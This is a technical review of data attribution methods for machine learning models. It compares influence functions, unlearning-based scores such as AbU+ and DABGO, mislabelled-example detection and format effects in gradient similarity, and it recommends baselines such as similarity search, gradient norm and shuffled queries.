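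The experiments left out 50 or 100 training examples per dataset, one at a time, and repeated each run with 100 seeds, for a total of 5,000 or 10,000 runs per dataset. Gradient-based scores agreed better with the reference when the reference was averaged over more seeds, and most of the gain came from the first 10 to 20. Using ten seeds would therefore give much of the benefit for a tenth of the compute.

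The dot product of gradients initially agreed well with the reference on some datasets, but its agreement fell as further training continued. Influence functions agreed more steadily, but never as closely as the dot product at its best. The formula from SOURCE may explain this, since it resembles the dot product when training is short and the influence function when training is long. Which method looks best therefore depends partly on the length of further training, and the right length is still an open question.

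Agreement was low for every method on CIFAR-10 photographs and on BERT fine-tuned to classify sentiment, the two settings closest to modern generative models. Even perfect agreement would not show that a method measures how much an example contributed to the model, because further training measures only how sensitive the finished model is to that example. A model that learned a fact from one document long ago may retain it through a few hundred further steps without that document. The reference score would then be near zero, even though the model might never have learned the fact without the document.

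### Training on the output and watching the training data

Unlearning reverses the usual procedure. Instead of removing a training example and measuring the query, it makes the model forget the query and measures which training examples the model now predicts worse. Attribution by Unlearning (AbU), a method for image generators, takes one step

θ′ = θ + (α/N) F⁻¹u

where u is the gradient of the query's loss, α sets the step size, N is the number of training examples and F is the Fisher information matrix, which serves as the curvature matrix. The score of example z is the rise in its loss, L(z; θ′) − L(z; θ).

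For a short step, this rise is about (α/N) vᵀF⁻¹u, where v is the training example's gradient. Because F is symmetric, the score is an ordinary influence function multiplied by a constant. Agreement between unlearning and an influence function is therefore weak evidence that either is right, since they are largely the same calculation. The two methods differ in how they approximate F and in how far the model moves.

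Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025) improved AbU in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* by replacing a diagonal approximation of F with EK-FAC, and called the result AbU+. One query took 2.28 hours on an A100 GPU because the method recomputes the loss on all 100,000 training images. For each of 110 generated images, they checked the scores by retraining the model without the top-ranked training images and measuring the loss on the generated image.

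Removing 500 random images raised this loss by about 0.0035, and so did removing 4,000, so the rise probably comes from retraining itself. The table shows the additional rise for each method, in thousandths.

| Method | Time per query | 500 images removed | 4,000 images removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel similarity | 0.6 s | 0.08 | 0.51 |
| Text similarity (CLIP) | 10 ms | 0.31 | 2.05 |
| Image similarity (DINO) | 12 ms | 1.25 | 4.59 |
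| TRAK | 3.8 min | 1.67 | 3.58 |
| D-TRAK | 47 s | 1.93 | 6.12 |
| AbU | 2.28 h | 2.06 | 6.31 |
| AbU+ | 2.28 h | 2.32 | 7.23 |
| Embedding trained to imitate AbU+ | 19 ms | 1.77 | 5.88 |

AbU+ did best on this measure. DINO, an image encoder that uses no information from the generator, did better than TRAK when 4,000 images were removed, and had more than half the effect of AbU+ at both removal sizes.

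The last row shows the fast method named in the paper's title. Wang and colleagues trained an embedding on AbU+ rankings for about 5,000 generated images, so that a nearest-neighbour search could replace the 2.28-hour computation. They also applied it to Stable Diffusion, a much larger generator, but retraining that model would have taken too much compute. They therefore tested only whether the embedding reproduced AbU+ rankings of 100,000 candidates, preselected by similarity to the query. This test would miss any influential image that doesn't resemble the query. They acknowledge that the embedding also inherits any mistakes in AbU+. On Stable Diffusion, the embedding needed text features to match AbU+ well, while image features mattered more on MS-COCO. Without retraining, we can't tell whether this reflects the generator or an error in AbU+.

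In 2025, Choi and colleagues at Sony AI applied unlearning to music, using a diagonal approximation of F. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* introduced DABGO, a method for language models that uses the same approximation. DABGO trains one copy of the model for ten steps to make the generated text less likely, and another for ten steps to make it more likely. A training passage's score is the absolute difference between its losses under the two copies.

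The paper suggests that the two directions capture complementary signals, but a simpler explanation is that using both cancels the curvature of the loss. Suppose a passage's loss has slope s and curvature c along the direction of the update. A unit step in that direction changes the loss by s + c/2, and a unit step in the opposite direction changes it by −s + c/2. Subtracting the second change from the first leaves 2s. A passage with no slope but a curvature of 4 would therefore score 2 with one direction and 0 with both.

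To test DABGO, the researchers trained small GPT-2-style models on Wikipedia abstracts and on Project Gutenberg books. They then took one training step on the top k passages and measured the percentage change, in either direction, in the probability of the generated text.

| Method | Wikipedia, k = 1 | Wikipedia, k = 10 | Gutenberg, k = 7 | Gutenberg, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 1.6 | 8.8 | 45.3 | 42.8 |
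| Word matching (BM25) | 159.1 | 57.0 | 110.2 | 104.4 |
| Text embeddings (Gecko) | 43.5 | 29.9 | 291.4 | 258.5 |
| TrackStar | 3.9 | 8.9 | 51.4 | 60.6 |
| DABGO | 133.8 | 77.7 | 235.6 | 470.7 |

DABGO usually did best for longer lists. However, word matching found a better single passage on Wikipedia, and text embeddings did better on the books up to k = 3 and again at k = 7. TrackStar, which scores compressed gradients, was barely better than random on Wikipedia. The measure ignores direction, so a method can also score well by picking passages that make the text less likely. DABGO's scores ignore direction too, which may give it an advantage in this test.

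The researchers also retrained the Gutenberg model without the top 20, 50 or 100 passages for each of four generated texts. The loss rose more when they removed DABGO's passages than when they removed those chosen by the other methods. This is more direct evidence, but it covers only four texts. The passages also overlap by half, so much of the text in a removed passage could remain in its neighbours.

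### Finding mislabelled examples

Another common test is to corrupt some training labels and check whether the scores can be used to find them. Vitel and Chhabra (2025) used this test in *First is Not Really Better Than Last* to study which layers of a language model give the best scores. They added label noise to eight language-understanding datasets, fine-tuned four models, and scored each training example by its influence on a validation set. They removed the 30% of examples with the lowest scores and retrained, with ten seeds per setting.

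In the larger models, Vitel and Chhabra generally got better results from early and middle attention layers than from the embedding layer, the first in the network, which earlier work had recommended. On Mistral 7B, accuracy after filtering was 10 to 15% higher with the best layers than with the worst, usually the classification head at the end.

They also compared ways of combining scores across layers and validation examples. Averaging lets one extreme score outweigh the others. If three validation examples give a training example scores of −1, −1 and 10, its average is 2.7, although two of the three mark it as harmful. Their alternatives are:

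- **Rank:** each layer and validation example ranks the training examples, and the program adds up the ranks.
- **Vote:** each layer and validation example gives k votes to the lowest-scoring training example, k − 1 to the next, and so on down to zero.

On Mistral, voting improved TracIn and DataInf, an influence function with a simplified inverse, on most datasets. It made cosine scores worse, perhaps because cosines already can't take extreme values. Voting also moved TracIn on the classification head from 12th place to joint first among the configurations tested, so advice about which layers to use depends on how one combines the scores. Part of the gain may come from the choice of validation examples, since ranking and voting skip those the model gets wrong, while averaging includes them.

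Vitel and Chhabra propose the noise detection rate as a way to avoid retraining for every setting. It is the share of mislabelled examples that fall in the lowest-scoring part of the ranking. With 30% of the data removed, random selection would find 30% of the mislabelled examples. The table shows how well this rate correlated with accuracy after filtering and retraining.

| Scores and how they were combined | RoBERTa-Large | Llama-3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
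|---|---|---|---|
| DataInf, average | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| DataInf, vote | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| TracIn, average | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| TracIn, vote | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Cosine, average | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Cosine, vote | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The rate is a useful first filter for choosing settings, but on Llama no configuration beat removing examples at random, even when it discarded a large share of the mislabelled ones. Many mislabelled examples were also ranked among the most helpful.

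Finding mislabelled examples is a limited test of attribution. They tend to have long gradients whatever the query is, so finding them is easier than tracing a particular output.

### Scores that follow the format of an answer

Plausible-looking examples can also rank highly because of a resemblance that has little to do with content. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* tests this by rewriting questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, including true/false, four lettered options and JSON. This gives 35 datasets, any two of which share a task, a format or neither. The researchers computed gradients for 64 examples from each dataset and compared every pair of datasets by average cosine similarity.

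Gradients within a dataset also differ from one another, which lowers the average cosine between datasets. To correct for this, the researchers divided the cosine between two datasets by the square root of the product of their internal cosines. If the cosine between them is 0.04 and each has an internal cosine of 0.10, the corrected value is 0.4.

The corrected cosine between datasets with the same format but different tasks was about 0.4. Between datasets with the same task but different classes of format, it was close to zero, no higher than between datasets that shared neither. The pattern held in eight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and from early pretraining checkpoints onwards.

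The paper also examined data that LESS, the cosine-based selection method, chose from a pool of 270,000 instruction examples. Examples whose answer was a letter were 3.7 times as common in the selection for a multiple-choice benchmark as in the pool. Step-by-step answers were 2.4 times as common in the selection for a reasoning benchmark, and short answers were 1.9 times as common in the selection for a question-answering benchmark.

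This is good evidence against reading a high cosine as a sign of shared skill or knowledge. It is weaker evidence about tracing one answer to its source, because averaging hides what is specific to each example. Even if two versions of a benchmark contain the same 64 questions, only one in 64 compared pairs has the same question in both formats. The experiment also covers only fine-tuning examples and plain gradient similarity, so the result may not hold for pretraining documents or for scores that correct for curvature.

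Format can also be a real cause of a model's answer. Training on multiple-choice questions makes a model more likely to answer with a letter, and the paper acknowledges that training on data in a benchmark's format often improves scores on it. If the question is why the model chose B over C, measuring the difference between those two answers removes much of what they share, including the format.

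### Baselines that every ranking should beat

Liu and colleagues compared image rankings from attribution methods with rankings from image encoders. The rankings differed mainly at the bottom, where CLIP put posters full of text and DINO, for a picture of skateboarding, put displays of food. At the top, the encoders' rankings looked about as convincing as those from the attribution methods, although they are based only on visual similarity.

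Text or image similarity is therefore the first baseline to include. For text, the baselines should include both word matching and an embedding, since each beat DABGO in some settings. Every method should also remove the same number of distinct examples. Liu and colleagues removed the top 2% for each of 20 queries, but similarity methods often chose the same images for several queries. On ArtBench-10, CLIP removed 10,349 distinct images and TID, their own method, removed 14,231. Larger removals are easier to detect, so part of CLIP's lower score may come from removing fewer images.

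The second baseline is gradient norm, which ranks training examples by the length of their gradients without using the query. If it finds mislabelled data nearly as well as the full method does, then the full method's success on that test is weak evidence that it attributes well. Methods that already divide by gradient length need a different query-free baseline, such as each example's average rank over many unrelated queries.

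The third is a shuffled query, which tests each query with the ranking computed for another and needs no new scores. Suppose one training step on a query's own top 100 documents lowers the loss on that query by 0.10, and a step on another query's top 100 lowers it by 0.08. Then only 0.02 of the improvement is specific to the query, and the rest comes from documents that would help many queries.

Using another query with the same answer format but a different subject shows how much of the result comes from format, while using one with the same subject in a different format shows how much comes from the subject. Because results can differ greatly between queries, it is better to subtract the baseline's result from the method's for each query before averaging, and to report how often the method beats the baseline.
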